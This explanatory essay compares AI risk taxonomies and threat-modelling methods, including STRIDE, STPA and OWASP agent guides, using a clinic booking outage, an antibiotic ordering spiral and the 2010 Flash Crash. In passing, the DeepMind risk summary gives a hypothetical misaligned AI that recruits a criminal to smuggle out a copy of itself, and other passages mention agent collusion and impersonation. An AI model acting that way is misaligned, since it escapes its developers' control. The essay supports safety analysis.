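This default tends to label fewer harms intentional than the MIT definition does. The shop manager who stops checking his AI agent's sales pitches expects that a few will be false. If a source described his expectations, the MIT coders should mark the false pitches as intentional. Hoffmann would probably mark them as unintentional, because the manager did not aim to deceive customers. The two schemes could therefore produce very different shares of intentional harm from the same facts, and neither share would measure how often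 someone acted in order to cause the harm.

*Who Owns This Agent?* classifies harms first by the operator's intent because the paper is about tracing a harmful agent to the account behind it, and a malicious operator will try to defeat the tracing, while a benign one has no reason to. The taxonomy then sorts benign failures by their source (the agent, the operator or the environment) and malicious abuse by its target. For example, if an operator misconfigured a price-monitoring agent so that it sent millions of queries an hour and slowed down another company's service, that would be an operator-side failure, whereas deliberately exhausting the service's resources would be an attack on a system.

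There is thus a category for an outage caused by one attacker and another for an outage caused by one badly configured agent. An outage caused by ten well-behaved agents fits neither, because no one intended it, no agent misread its goal, and no operator set an agent up wrongly. It doesn't fit the environment category either, which covers outside content that redirects an agent, such as a planted instruction. Tracing the outage wouldn't help the clinic much, since it would lead to ten accounts that had each made one reasonable request.

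### Schemes with a category for structure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The outage involved no malice, and only the booking service broke, which need not contain any AI. That leaves systemic risks, but the ones the report discusses are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. A brief outage at one clinic has little in common with these beyond being unplanned.

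A more exact definition comes from Google DeepMind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas of risk. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.)

- **Misuse:** a user instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** an AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
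- **Mistakes:** an AI system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they will.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

The ten-agent outage is a structural risk under this definition. If any one patient had called off her agent, or any one agent had been more cautious, nine queries would still have arrived at once.

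Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy they need. For instance, a malicious user and a misaligned AI system are both adversaries, but defending against them takes different methods. They stress that the four areas are not a categorisation, because the areas overlap and do not cover everything. A misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

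The harm in the city where letting agents converge on charging tenants looks structural, since one agent that behaved differently would only lose deals. But Shah and colleagues define what a system "knows" very broadly, to include biases that it acquired in training and could not put into words. If the convention grew out of such a bias, as it did in Ashery and colleagues' experiments, the same harm might also count as misalignment.

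### Schemes that start from another question

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts societal-scale risks with a decision tree whose first question is whether a unified group made the technology. If not, the risk belongs under "diffusion of responsibility", which the paper illustrates with a "production web" of automated companies. Questions about what the makers expected or intended apply only if a unified group made the technology.

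If ten firms made the ten agents, the outage falls under diffusion of responsibility. The name fits, although the tree is meant for much larger harms. If one firm made all ten, the outage falls under the other branch, probably as the type for technology with a bigger impact than its makers expected. The distinction is useful for prevention, even though patients would notice no difference. One firm could tell all its agents to wait a random few minutes before sending a query, while ten firms would have to agree to do so.

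The category does not map neatly onto other schemes. When Slattery and colleagues coded Critch and Russell's risks by type of harm, they put them under subdomains such as competitive dynamics and governance failure, and none under multi-agent risks.

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent risks by the agents' goals and by how people want the agents to behave together. Slattery and colleagues summarise the three resulting types:

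- **Miscoordination** occurs when agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. In one test, driving models trained on American and Indian conventions all tried to make way for an emergency vehicle, and blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios.
- **Conflict** occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals compete in harmful ways, for example over a shared resource.
- **Collusion** occurs when agents cooperate in ways that people do not want.

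At the clinic, the type of failure depends on how many appointments there are. If there are six, the ten agents are rivals, and the outage is a conflict. If there are fifty, every patient could have had an appointment, and the outage looks more like miscoordination, although each agent is still acting for a different person. This difference affects the remedy, whatever anyone intended. With fifty appointments, the agents have good reason to follow a rule about taking turns. With six, an agent gains by jumping the queue, so somebody has to enforce the rule.

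In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian examines how AI and its surroundings affect each other. He distinguishes pre-existing structural causes, causes within the AI systems, and harmful feedback loops. Releasing all the appointments at nine is a structural cause because it rewards everyone for arriving at the same moment. A feedback loop could follow if patients who telephone keep missing out and get agents of their own, which would make the next outage more likely. This approach explains more of what happened than any single label, but it would be awkward in a database because two coders could reasonably choose different parts of the incident to classify.

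The table shows where the ten-agent outage lands in each scheme.

| Scheme | Question that comes first | Where the outage lands |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Did a human or an AI system cause it, and was the outcome expected? | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| Hoffmann | Was the harm intentional? | Unintentional: integration harm |
| *Who Owns This Agent?* | Did the operator seek the harm? | Unintentional, but none of the listed sources fits |
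| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Was it malicious use, a malfunction or something systemic? | Systemic risks, by elimination |
| Shah and colleagues | Which actor, if any, has bad intent? | Structural risks |
| Critch and Russell | Did a unified group make the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility, if several firms made the agents |
| Hammond and colleagues | What are the agents' goals, and how should they behave together? | Conflict or miscoordination, depending on the number of appointments |
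| Kilian | How do AI and its surroundings act on each other? | A structural cause, perhaps with a feedback loop |

### The single-change test

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether the outage is a structural risk depends on how many agents query the service. Suppose four of the patients have recovered and cancelled their requests, so only six agents query it at nine. The service still fails because its limit is five, but any one of the six could have prevented the outage by staying away, so it is not a structural risk. The nearest alternative is a mistake, since an AI system produced a short output that helped to cause harm without knowing that it would. With a seventh agent, the outage would be structural again because no single agent could have prevented it by staying away.

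Cases like this need not be rare. If each of the ten agents independently queries at nine with probability *p*, the chance that exactly six do so is

210 × *p*⁶ × (1 − *p*)⁴.

| Queries at nine o'clock | Share of mornings if *p* = 0.5 | Share of mornings if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Five or fewer: no outage | 62.3% | 0.2% |
| Exactly six: any one agent could have prevented the outage | 20.5% | 1.1% |
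| Seven or more: no single agent could have prevented it | 17.2% | 98.7% |

The outages all involve the same agents, service and mechanism, but when *p* is 0.5, about 54% of them fail the test and the rest pass.

The warning that the areas overlap doesn't solve this. It allows one outage to belong to two areas, but the six-agent outage still fails the definition of a structural risk, and the ten-agent outage still meets it. The grouping is meant to separate risks that need different remedies, but these two outages need the same ones. The clinic should queue incoming queries or release its appointments at different times, whether six agents arrive or ten. With exactly six, one considerate patient could also have prevented the outage, but only if she had known that morning that there were exactly five others.

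The definition is about a harm that has already happened. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's earlier version works better here because it is about the level of risk, which they thought would often stay much the same whichever single agent changed its behaviour. If one of the ten patients gives up her agent for good, outages fall from 38% of mornings to 25% when *p* is 0.5, but only from 99.8% to 99.2% when *p* is 0.9. The risk therefore becomes more structural as the habit spreads, and the classification no longer depends on who happened to be well that morning. But it becomes a matter of degree, so anyone who wants separate categories has to choose a threshold.

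It is also unclear whose behaviour counts as "one person's". If the clinic manager's counts, even the ten-agent outage fails the test, because she could have prevented it by adding a queue. Few harms would pass if every official, supplier and regulator counted. The definition is more useful if it covers only those whose actions combined to produce the harm, but Shah and colleagues do not say so explicitly.

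They also leave open what counts as one system. If all ten agents run on copies of the same model, its developer could make every copy wait for a random interval before sending a query. That would change one system's safety controls if the copies count as one system, and ten systems' controls if they don't.

The test doesn't always give a clear answer for harms that come in degrees. When two shops both skip their checks, either one could prevent half the buyers' losses by checking again.

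Shah and colleagues' later description of structural risks fits the outage less well. No human or AI system intends these risks, and their causes act slowly enough that there is in principle plenty of time to respond. The paper's examples include AI companions that replace human relationships, a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy, and shifts in the balance between military attack and defence. It describes mistakes as happening so fast that the surrounding society can be treated as constant. A service that fails within a second of nine o'clock seems closer to a mistake. But its cause could also be considered slow, since patients took months to adopt their agents and the clinic could have prepared. Both readings are reasonable, so the scheme has no settled place for a fast collapse involving many agents.

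Either way, it is outside the paper's scope. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They set structural risks aside because these are a much larger group, each may need its own solution, and an AI developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions. Some may require a political debate about what a solution would be. This is a fair account of a developer's position. Shah and colleagues do expect better alignment techniques to help others carry out whatever solutions are found. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from them much less likely than from misuse or misalignment.

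The classifications do list some remedies for mistakes, which would apply if the clinic classed its outage as one. One is to check each action for safety before an agent takes it, but a single booking query would pass. Another is to deploy agents in stages, which might reveal the limit if one firm controlled all of them. The main remedy is to make AI systems more capable, but the larger models did worse in Mori and Johnson's simulations.

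## How does a threat model work when there is no attacker?

Organisations that try to foresee harm usually give attacks to a security team and failures to a safety team. To a security engineer, a threat model is a formal characterisation of the attacker, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) puts it. It covers who might attack, why, and with what capabilities. A safety engineer more often starts from a component and asks how it could break. Here, "threat model" is used more broadly to mean a structured account of what could harm a system, by what route and with what effect.

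The split between malicious and accidental harm works well for a stolen password or a cracked valve. But suppose a wholesaler has 100 crates of an antibiotic to sell each week. Two pharmacy chains need 50 crates each, and an independent pharmacist needs 10. The wholesaler's software divides the stock in proportion to the orders, and buyers pay only for what they receive. The pharmacist orders 10 crates by telephone, while each chain uses an AI agent instructed to secure 50 crates a week. If the wholesaler filled 80% of last week's order, the agent orders 62.5 crates this week, because 80% of 62.5 is 50.

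| Week | Each chain orders | All orders | Each chain receives | The pharmacist receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 110 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 55 | 120 | 45.8 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 70 | 150 | 46.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 95 | 200 | 47.5 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 145 | 300 | 48.3 | 3.3 |

By week 10 the pharmacist receives half of what her patients need. The chains' managers don't want this and may not know she exists.

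Let *C* be the stock, *R* the combined needs of the buyers whose agents follow this rule, and *H* the orders of everyone else. If all the orders add up to *T* one week, then the next week they add up to

(*R* / *C*) × *T* + *H*.

When both chains use the rule, *R* and *C* are both 100, so the total rises by the pharmacist's 10 crates every week indefinitely. If only one chain used it, *R* would be 50 and *H* would be 60, and the total would settle at 120. That chain would order 60 crates and receive exactly 50. A developer who tested one agent against ordinary buyers would see it order a little too much and then level off.

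### Looking for an attack, then for a failure

Security teams often use a checklist called STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*. Its name comes from the initials of six types of threat. An analyst who applied it to the antibiotic orders in week 10 would find very little.

| Threat type | What the analyst looks for | What she finds |
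|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone posing as someone else | Every order comes from the buyer it names |
| Tampering | Unauthorised changes to data | The orders and stock figures are as their owners entered them |
| Repudiation | Someone denying what they did | Both chains acknowledge their orders |
| Information disclosure | Data reaching someone who shouldn't have it | Each buyer sees only its own orders and deliveries |
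| Denial of service | Legitimate users losing access | The pharmacist gets half of what she needs, but nobody is trying to keep it from her |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gaining powers they shouldn't have | The wholesaler's terms let anyone order any amount |

Five of the six entries stay empty. Too little disclosure is even part of the problem, since the wholesaler could divide the stock sensibly if it knew how much each buyer really needed.

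Denial of service describes the effect but not the cause. An analyst could fill in the entry by supposing that one chain inflates its orders to starve a rival. That might lead her to recommend a limit on orders, which would help. But she would have had to invent an attacker, and other common defences, such as checking identities or blocking hostile accounts, would achieve nothing.

Ken Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, objects that STRIDE does not explicitly consider interactions among AI agents. Bishop Fox, a security firm, objects that STRIDE depends on sorting a system into actors, processes, data stores and data flows, while an AI agent can be all four. The firm recommends treating agents like potential insider threats. But in the antibiotic case, a chain that watched its agent for disloyalty would find it doing what the chain had asked.

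A safety team would more likely do a component failure analysis. The best-known version is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers go through the parts one at a time and list how each could fail, what would follow and how serious it would be. The chain's agent could send no order, order the wrong drug or send the same order twice. The wholesaler's software could miscount the stock or divide it wrongly, and a van could break down. None of these failures has happened, and every part does what its owner specified.

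A thorough engineer would probably add "orders too much" to the list of ways the agent could fail. She would also have to record the effect on the chain, which would normally be a surplus. But the chain is still receiving less than it needs, so she would have little reason to rate the problem as serious. The harm falls on another firm's customer, who doesn't appear in the chain's analysis.

Such methods miss whatever comes from the interaction of the components, as Mylius (2025) notes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*.

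### Deliberate but not malicious

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004), meant for both safety and security engineers, classifies faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether a fault is in hardware or software. Two of these viewpoints, objective and intent, are easy to confuse. The objective is malicious if someone introduced the fault in order to cause harm, while the intent is deliberate if the fault came from a decision someone knowingly made. In the rest of this discussion, "intent" means something closer to the paper's "objective".

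| | Deliberate | Not deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | A chain inflates its orders to put the pharmacist out of business | No such faults, since malice involves a decision |
| **Not malicious** | A chain lets its agent inflate orders to keep its own shelves full | A clerk types 500 instead of 50 |

The antibiotic case belongs at the bottom left, the entry people overlook when they divide harms into attacks and accidents. This kind of fault is familiar in engineering. Designers accept a weaker product to save money or make it faster, and operators break a procedure to get through an emergency without realising the damage this could do. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people often recognise such a decision as a fault only after the system has failed.

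This gives each chain's decision a suitable label, but it doesn't quite describe the combined result. In the 2004 scheme, a system fails when its service departs from correct service, and a fault is the supposed cause of an error that can lead to such a failure. Applying these definitions therefore requires someone to specify correct service. The wholesaler and the two chains have each specified it for their own software, but nobody has specified it for all three together.

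### Accidents in complex systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow traced the danger to two properties of how a system is put together. A system is interactively complex if its parts affect one another in ways that its operators did not plan and cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that there is no time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will eventually have a serious accident however careful people are, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding new interactions.

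The antibiotic market is complex in this sense, because each agent's order lowers the share of orders that the wholesaler can fill, and the other agent reacts to that share. But it is not tightly coupled, since a week passes between orders and someone has plenty of time to make a phone call. If the agents placed orders every minute and the wholesaler's software filled them just as quickly, the pharmacist would be down to half her supply in about ten minutes. Automation can therefore tighten the coupling without any change to the rules.

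The typical accident Perrow describes still begins with failures, usually several small ones that combine in a way nobody expected. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and a misleading indicator led the operators to think it had closed. The antibiotic case differs because no component fails.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, went further and argued that accidents can happen without any component failing. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators thought the software had most likely treated a brief false signal from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The software met its requirements, which did not mention this signal, although engineers knew the legs could produce it.

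*RL-STPA* (2026) explains that users of Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treat accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than as chains of component failures. They look for the constraint that should have kept the system safe and ask why nobody imposed it.

### The antibiotic case in STPA

Mylius, following the handbook that Leveson wrote with John Thomas, divides STPA into four stages.

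The analyst begins with losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Here, one loss is that patients go without an antibiotic, and another is that the antibiotic expires unused. She then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard is that the wholesaler divides scarce stock according to orders that no longer reflect need. Another is that the chains have ordered far more than they can use. The second hazard does no harm while stock is short, so the analyst has to consider the worst case. If a delayed shipment let the wholesaler fill every order in week 10, each chain would receive 95 crates and need only 50.

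Each hazard can be restated as a constraint. Orders used to allocate scarce stock must reflect need, and no buyer may order more than it can use before the stock expires.

At the second stage, the analyst draws the control structure. A controller is a person, team or program that acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. The chains' managers instruct their agents, the agents send orders, and the wholesaler's software decides on deliveries. Each agent's only feedback is the size of its own delivery. The pharmacist knows that her patients are going without, but she controls only her own order, and news of her shortage reaches neither the agents nor the wholesaler's software. The diagram shows this missing feedback path before anyone has considered whether a part might break.

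The third stage is to find unsafe control actions by checking whether each action could lead to a hazard in any of four ways.

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The wholesaler sets no limit on orders during the shortage |
| Someone takes it and it causes a hazard | An agent orders 95 crates for a chain that needs 50 |
| It comes at the wrong time | An agent cuts its order only after a large shipment has left the warehouse |
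| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The wholesaler lifts its limit before supplies have recovered |

At the last stage, the analyst works out why these things would happen. The agent orders 95 crates because it treats last week's delivery rate as something it can't affect, when its own order helps to push that rate down. The wholesaler sets no limit because inflated orders cost it nothing.

An obvious remedy is to allocate scarce stock by last year's purchases instead of this week's orders. The pharmacist would then get 9.1 crates every week, and the chains would gain nothing by ordering more than they needed. The shortage would remain, but the chains' orders would no longer shift it onto her. No step of this analysis requires an attacker or a broken part.

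Some evidence suggests that the method is worth the effort. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google, published in 2021, in which two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They judged that knowing about the defects they found in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius also applied the method to one published scenario about an AI agent inside an AI company, and concluded that it can reveal causes that less structured methods may miss. Mylius is an advocate of the method, and his demonstration doesn't show how often a good team using another method would have found the same causes.

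### When nobody controls the whole

Google could fix what its engineers found because it owned the service. In the antibiotic case, one wholesaler handles every order and can likewise change its sharing rule without asking anyone.

Now suppose there are five wholesalers. Each agent places its full order with all five, planning to keep the first one confirmed and cancel the rest. Every wholesaler sees demand that is up to five times too high. If one of them sets a strict limit, the agents rely more on the other four. The constraint is still that orders should reflect need, but nobody can impose it.

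STPA represents a system as "a hierarchy of controllers imposing constraints on controlled processes" (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). One of the constraints in that paper is that safeguards must match or exceed the capabilities of the deployed AI model at all times. This is demanding, but the organisation deploying the model is clearly the one that has to meet it. With five wholesalers and two chains, there is no controller at the top of the hierarchy. A health ministry could take that role if it had the legal power to limit orders and could see all of them.

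The analyst also needs information that separate owners may not share. The spiral depends on both agents' rules, and a chain may regard its purchasing strategy as a trade secret. Owners may disagree about what counts as a loss. An empty shelf is a disaster for the pharmacist but matters little to a chain, which might even gain her customers. In Mylius's demonstration, all six listed losses fall on the AI company, though he notes that a full analysis could include losses to other people. If the two chains tried to solve the problem by agreeing how to divide the stock, they might break competition law.

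The most practical guidance on harm without an attacker is *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) published a year before their report on risks and controls. It avoids these difficulties by covering only "governed" systems, in which one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. It describes six ways in which groups of agents can fail with no adversary present. In one of them, "mixed motive dynamics", agents pursue objectives that are sensible individually but produce a worse result for the group, much as in the antibiotic case. Other failures include agents reinforcing each other's errors and misjudging what other agents know. Reid and colleagues call their work on governed systems a first step, and leave business partnerships and competitive markets to future work.

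Drawing the control structure is still useful when nobody controls the whole system, because it shows which powers are missing and who might be given them. But the analyst can't expect anyone to act on her constraints.

### Guidance for AI agents

Several groups who write about AI agents describe the central problem in similar terms. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". *SoK*, a survey by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, opens with the sentence "Safe agents can fail together." Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in these systems "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can make up an unsafe system.

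The antibiotic case shows that the claim is true, provided that "safe" means safe when tested alone or among ordinary buyers. It doesn't show how often this happens. Yang and colleagues warn that it is easy to mistake a failure that merely occurs in a system with many agents for one that their interaction caused.

Most security guidance adopts the principle but still directs analysts to look for an attacker. Yang and colleagues themselves organise attacks by the adversary's position, the interface the attack uses and the resulting risk. An analyst classifying the antibiotic case this way would have nothing to enter for the adversary's position.

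In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a list of the top ten risks for AI agents, compiled with more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The eighth item, cascading failures, covers "a single fault or malicious event" that spreads through linked agents, according to *Agentic Security*, a presentation by one of the project's leaders (Sotiropoulos, 2026). This allows for harm without an adversary. In Sotiropoulos's example, a detection agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack, other defence agents act on its alert, and together they shut down a healthy network. The false alarm may be a simple error or the work of an intruder. But the category still requires an initial fault or attack, and there is none in the antibiotic case.

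A separate OWASP document on scoring the vulnerabilities of AI agents comes closer. Among the risks of cascading failure, it lists "harmful collaboration", in which many agents each follow safe and valid instructions but interact in unexpected ways and cause damage together. That describes the antibiotic case exactly. However, the document defines cascading failure as the result of a security compromise in one agent, so a reader who relied on the definition would miss harmful collaboration. All five of its example scenarios also involve a compromised agent or an attacker.

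MAESTRO, which Huang proposed as a better fit for AI agents than STRIDE, has a similar gap between its aims and the threats it lists. He says older methods fall short on agents that compete for resources and "inadvertently create a harmful outcome". MAESTRO divides an AI system into seven layers and lists threats for each. The layer where agents deal with one another and with users has thirteen threats, nearly all of them attacks or deception, such as impersonation and false reviews. A few could arise innocently, including inaccurate descriptions of what an agent can do, but none involves honest agents competing for the same stock.

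OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the organisation's list of threats to systems with several agents. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, compared it with 17 classes of threat and judged that it missed ten and only partly covered seven. Some of these need no attacker. In "goal drift", for instance, agents pass a task along a chain and each changes it slightly. A pharmacy manager might ask for well-stocked shelves, a planning agent might turn this into a target of 50 crates, and a purchasing agent might try to meet the target at any price. The guide covers people manipulating an agent's goals, but not goals that change without anyone manipulating them.

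A larger comparison has less clear results. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats on a three-point scale. OWASP's agentic work ranked first, with 65.3% coverage. The frameworks were weakest on non-determinism, which roughly means that the same agents may behave differently each time. They averaged 1.231 there, while Nguyen and colleagues had expected at least 2. Nguyen and colleagues also state that no framework covers most of any category, which is hard to reconcile with 65.3% overall. That percentage may be an average score of 1.96 out of 3 rather than the share of threats covered.

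Nguyen and colleagues drafted the original list of about 1,700 threats with generative AI, which they prompted to reason adversarially, and then had an expert review it. The comparison therefore mostly measures how well the frameworks cover attacks, and a high score would not mean that a framework could deal with the antibiotic case.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make the most serious attempt to fit unplanned harm into a security framework, but they do it by broadening the word "attacker". Their list of potential attackers runs from states and criminals to "simply unintentionally misbehaving agents". They propose recording whether the intent behind an attack came from a human's instructions, something the agent learned, or a mixture of the two. This is sensible, because the source of the intent helps people decide whether to restrict a user, retrain a model or limit what can be delegated.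 But none of these categories fits the antibiotic case, because no person or agent intended to deprive the pharmacist.

They recognise the difficulty when they discuss swarms of agents that overwhelm a target. These swarms, which can form without any hostile plan, "blur the line between attack and accident". Their category for conflicts and social dilemmas would suit the antibiotic case quite well, because it covers agents whose mixed incentives lead them to overuse something they share, whether or not anyone means harm.

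Schroeder de Witt and colleagues place the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, in two different categories and give inconsistent accounts of its cause. In a case study under "cascade attacks", they report that later research found high-frequency trading algorithms had contributed to the crash but not caused it. Under conflicts, they use the crash to show that algorithms pursuing narrow profits can together trigger a plunge.

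## Was the 2010 Flash Crash an accident, a crime or neither?

Researchers still disagree about what caused the Flash Crash, but they largely agree on the order of events. Bart Chilton, then a member of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), said in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that markets had been skittish all day, largely because of bad economic news from Europe. By mid-afternoon, sellers were struggling to find buyers.

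At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a group of mutual funds, which researchers later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the group was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long it took.

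High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold little for long, bought some of these contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis while selling the matching shares, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market. From about 2:42, the E-mini lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. By 2:45:28, orders to buy only about 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level.

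Some individual shares reached their most extreme prices after the pause. Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50, while Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from small investors, some of whom had left standing instructions to sell if a price fell.

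### A large order among fast traders

In a joint report that autumn, the staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) attributed the crash to the combination of a nervous market and a very large order executed in a disruptive way. Chilton's summary was that "there was no one culprit".

The 9% rule tied the fund's sales to trading volume, which seems prudent because a busy market can usually absorb more sales. But high-frequency traders can also create volume by selling the same contracts to one another, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. The fund's program would then sell faster even if nobody new wanted to buy.

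Figures in Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* suggest how much difference this could make. In the three days before 6 May, about 5,900 E-minis changed hands in an average minute. At that pace, a program with a 9% share would have sold about 530 a minute and needed two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000. On 6 May the program sold about 35,000 in its first thirteen minutes, roughly five times as fast. Hot-potato trading can't explain all of the extra volume, since many other people were selling too.

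Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, simulated the interaction. Two simulated traders follow a high-frequency rule. If the price has just dropped by at least two of the smallest possible steps, they sell to everyone bidding the best price, then offer to buy one step lower. They do the reverse when the price rises. A third trader, representing everyone else, buys and sells at random. The table gives the share of 17-minute runs in which the price moved by more than 5% within about a minute.

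| Share of turns that go to the ordinary trader | Crashes with balanced trading | Crashes with extra selling, as from the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

When the ordinary trader has 70% of the turns, the extra selling doubles the number of crashes. When that share is 10%, most of the crashes would probably have happened anyway. The effect of the same order therefore depends on how many other people are still trading.

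Real markets don't crash every half hour, so the percentages are not realistic. Aldrich and colleagues call the traders' rules stylised and accept that other models could also produce a crash. But theirs produces one without a faulty program or a dishonest trader.

### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including which of more than 15,000 accounts bought and sold. They looked for accounts that traded heavily without building up large positions, and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. These 16 made up 34% of trading volume on the first three days and 29% on the day of the crash.

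The high-frequency traders could not have absorbed the selling. During the fall, investors reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought, and those traders never held more than about 4,000 between them. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell considerably further as they did so.

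This was much how they normally traded. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and the price did not change significantly as the market fell. On the days before the crash, the traders already tended to take the last orders at a price just before it moved. They normally made 34% of the sales that used up an existing offer to buy, but 55% of such sales immediately before the best available price dropped. Other buyers usually place new orders soon afterwards, but very few buyers were left on 6 May, so the same habit could do more damage.

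Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded in an earlier version of *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The published version concentrates on the narrower finding that these traders' trading pattern stayed the same. The two conclusions are compatible, because traders can amplify a fall that something else started without changing how they trade. The evidence that their pattern stayed the same is not conclusive, though, because the fall lasted only thirteen minutes and a real change might not be statistically significant in so little data.

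### The trader who meant to deceive

Almost five years later, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in suburban London. He used spoofing, or placing orders that the trader means to cancel. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply might enter many offers to sell at slightly above the current price. Other traders can see these offers and may think a lot of people want to sell. If they lower their own prices, the spoofer buys from them and cancels the offers. He runs little risk of having to sell, because cheaper offers trade first.

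According to the criminal complaint, Sarao's program typically offered 600 contracts at each of four prices, 2,400 in all. The CFTC alleged that the value of his orders on 6 May ranged from $170 million to more than $200 million. For a time they made up 20% to 29% of all visible offers to sell and nearly equalled all the orders to buy.

Sarao's orders may have had little effect on the price. Aldrich and colleagues studied 34 trading days in 2010 and 2011, comparing changes in the balance of visible orders with price changes over the next five seconds. They estimated that adding 2,400 offers at the prices Sarao favoured lowered the E-mini's price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent). In the crash, the price fell by about 500 basis points, some 37,000 times as much. The estimated effect was statistically significant only when they included the day of the crash, as one would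 expect if Sarao's program happened to be running while the price fell for other reasons.

Experts working for the government had found that such orders significantly affected prices. An average over 34 days also can't show what happened in a market close to collapse. Aldrich and colleagues concede that Sarao's orders might have driven some traders away, and that in such a fragile market any of millions of actions could have started the fall. His orders might then pass the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without a given act, but an honest sale by someone else might pass it too.

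The government never alleged that Sarao intended a crash. It did allege that he had manipulated prices on at least a dozen days, but the market did not fall nearly as far on any of the others. Aldrich and colleagues infer that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen the crash. If so, he intended the false signals but was not even negligent about the crash. He made nearly a million dollars from that day's fall, according to The London Economic, but that doesn't show he wanted a crash.

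### What counts as manipulation

American law defines spoofing by the trader's intent. The CFTC quotes the definition Congress added in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010: bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Honest traders also cancel orders all the time, for instance when the price moves, so the number of cancellations doesn't prove spoofing. Prosecutors have to show that the trader already planned to cancel when placing the order. King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement* notes that recklessness is not enough even in the CFTC's civil cases.

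Spoofing depends on what the trader intends to do with the order, not on how the order affects the market. A spoofer is therefore guilty even if prices barely move, and a fund isn't guilty of spoofing if its genuine order causes a panic. Congress passed the spoofing provision two months after the crash, so it couldn't apply to Sarao's orders on 6 May, although older fraud law could.

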